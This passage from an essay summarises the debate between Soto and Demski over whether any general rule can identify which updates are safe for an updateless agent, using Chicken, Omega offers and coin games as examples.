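Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about mathematics, doubts that any general rule can identify which updates are safe for an agent. An update is unsafe if others would have treated the agent better had its actions not depended on what it learned. In Chicken, for example, a driver who responds to the opponent's move invites the opponent to keep going. But if both drivers commit early to going straight because their priors imply that the other will probably give way, they crash.

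Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they respond to it as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed that they can observe anything they like, but they still have to decide how much their actions should depend on what they observe. A UDT agent decides this using its prior, so agents with different priors decide differently, and no rule settles the question for all of them.

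He raised the same doubt about Demski's suggestion that an agent could be updateful about which beliefs it endorses and updateless about the rest. Those beliefs are also part of the world, so somebody could punish the agent for updating on them, as the lizards do when they demand refusal whatever the machine learns about human priors. Demski was willing to assume that such cases don't occur to get clean results, as long as the resulting theory still behaved fairly sensibly when they did.

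Soto also doubted that open-minded updatelessness avoids the trade-off. He thought it was only a way to explore which partial commitments look best given what we know now. Another commenter defended it as a standard for choosing, arguing that closing its mind can be the right choice for an agent under the theory if the agent knows of specific ways in which staying open-minded could hurt it and gives them enough weight. Without such knowledge, assuming that staying open-minded does more harm than good would be arbitrary.

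Demski thought that an agent facing repeated offers from Omega could accept a limited number of times, or some fraction of the time, and so keep part of the gain from being updateless without giving up too much in any one branch. Soto replied that this doesn't make the tradeoff any easier in a single case. Someone with five cakes can eat some and keep the others, but can't both eat and keep the same one. Demski saw no conflict, since he was talking about many decisions and Soto about one.

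The one-coin game confirms both of them. An agent that pays in alternate weeks expects to gain $2,475 a week under its original prior, half of what it would expect from paying every week, and on tails it loses an average of $50 a week instead of $100. Each refusal still costs $4,950 under the original prior, and each payment still costs $100 under the updated one. Alternating forever also violates Eventual Learning, which requires the agent to eventually stop paying for good. Paying a fixed fraction of the time therefore needs some other justification, such as a bargain between the branches.

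In the fresh-coin game, however, an agent can learn whether its visitor is Omega or No-mega and lose nothing. Soto's conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that every update puts the agent at a strategic disadvantage. His point holds for rules meant to work in every possible environment, since for any such rule one can describe a predictor that penalizes it.

Soto and Demski drew different lessons about what to work on. Soto would study people's actual priors and environment, and try to predict where learning is likely to backfire. Demski wants to know what kinds of AI systems people should build, and he thinks general theory can help even if it starts from unrealistic assumptions. His example is Newtonian gravity, most of whose practical predictions survived the move to general relativity.
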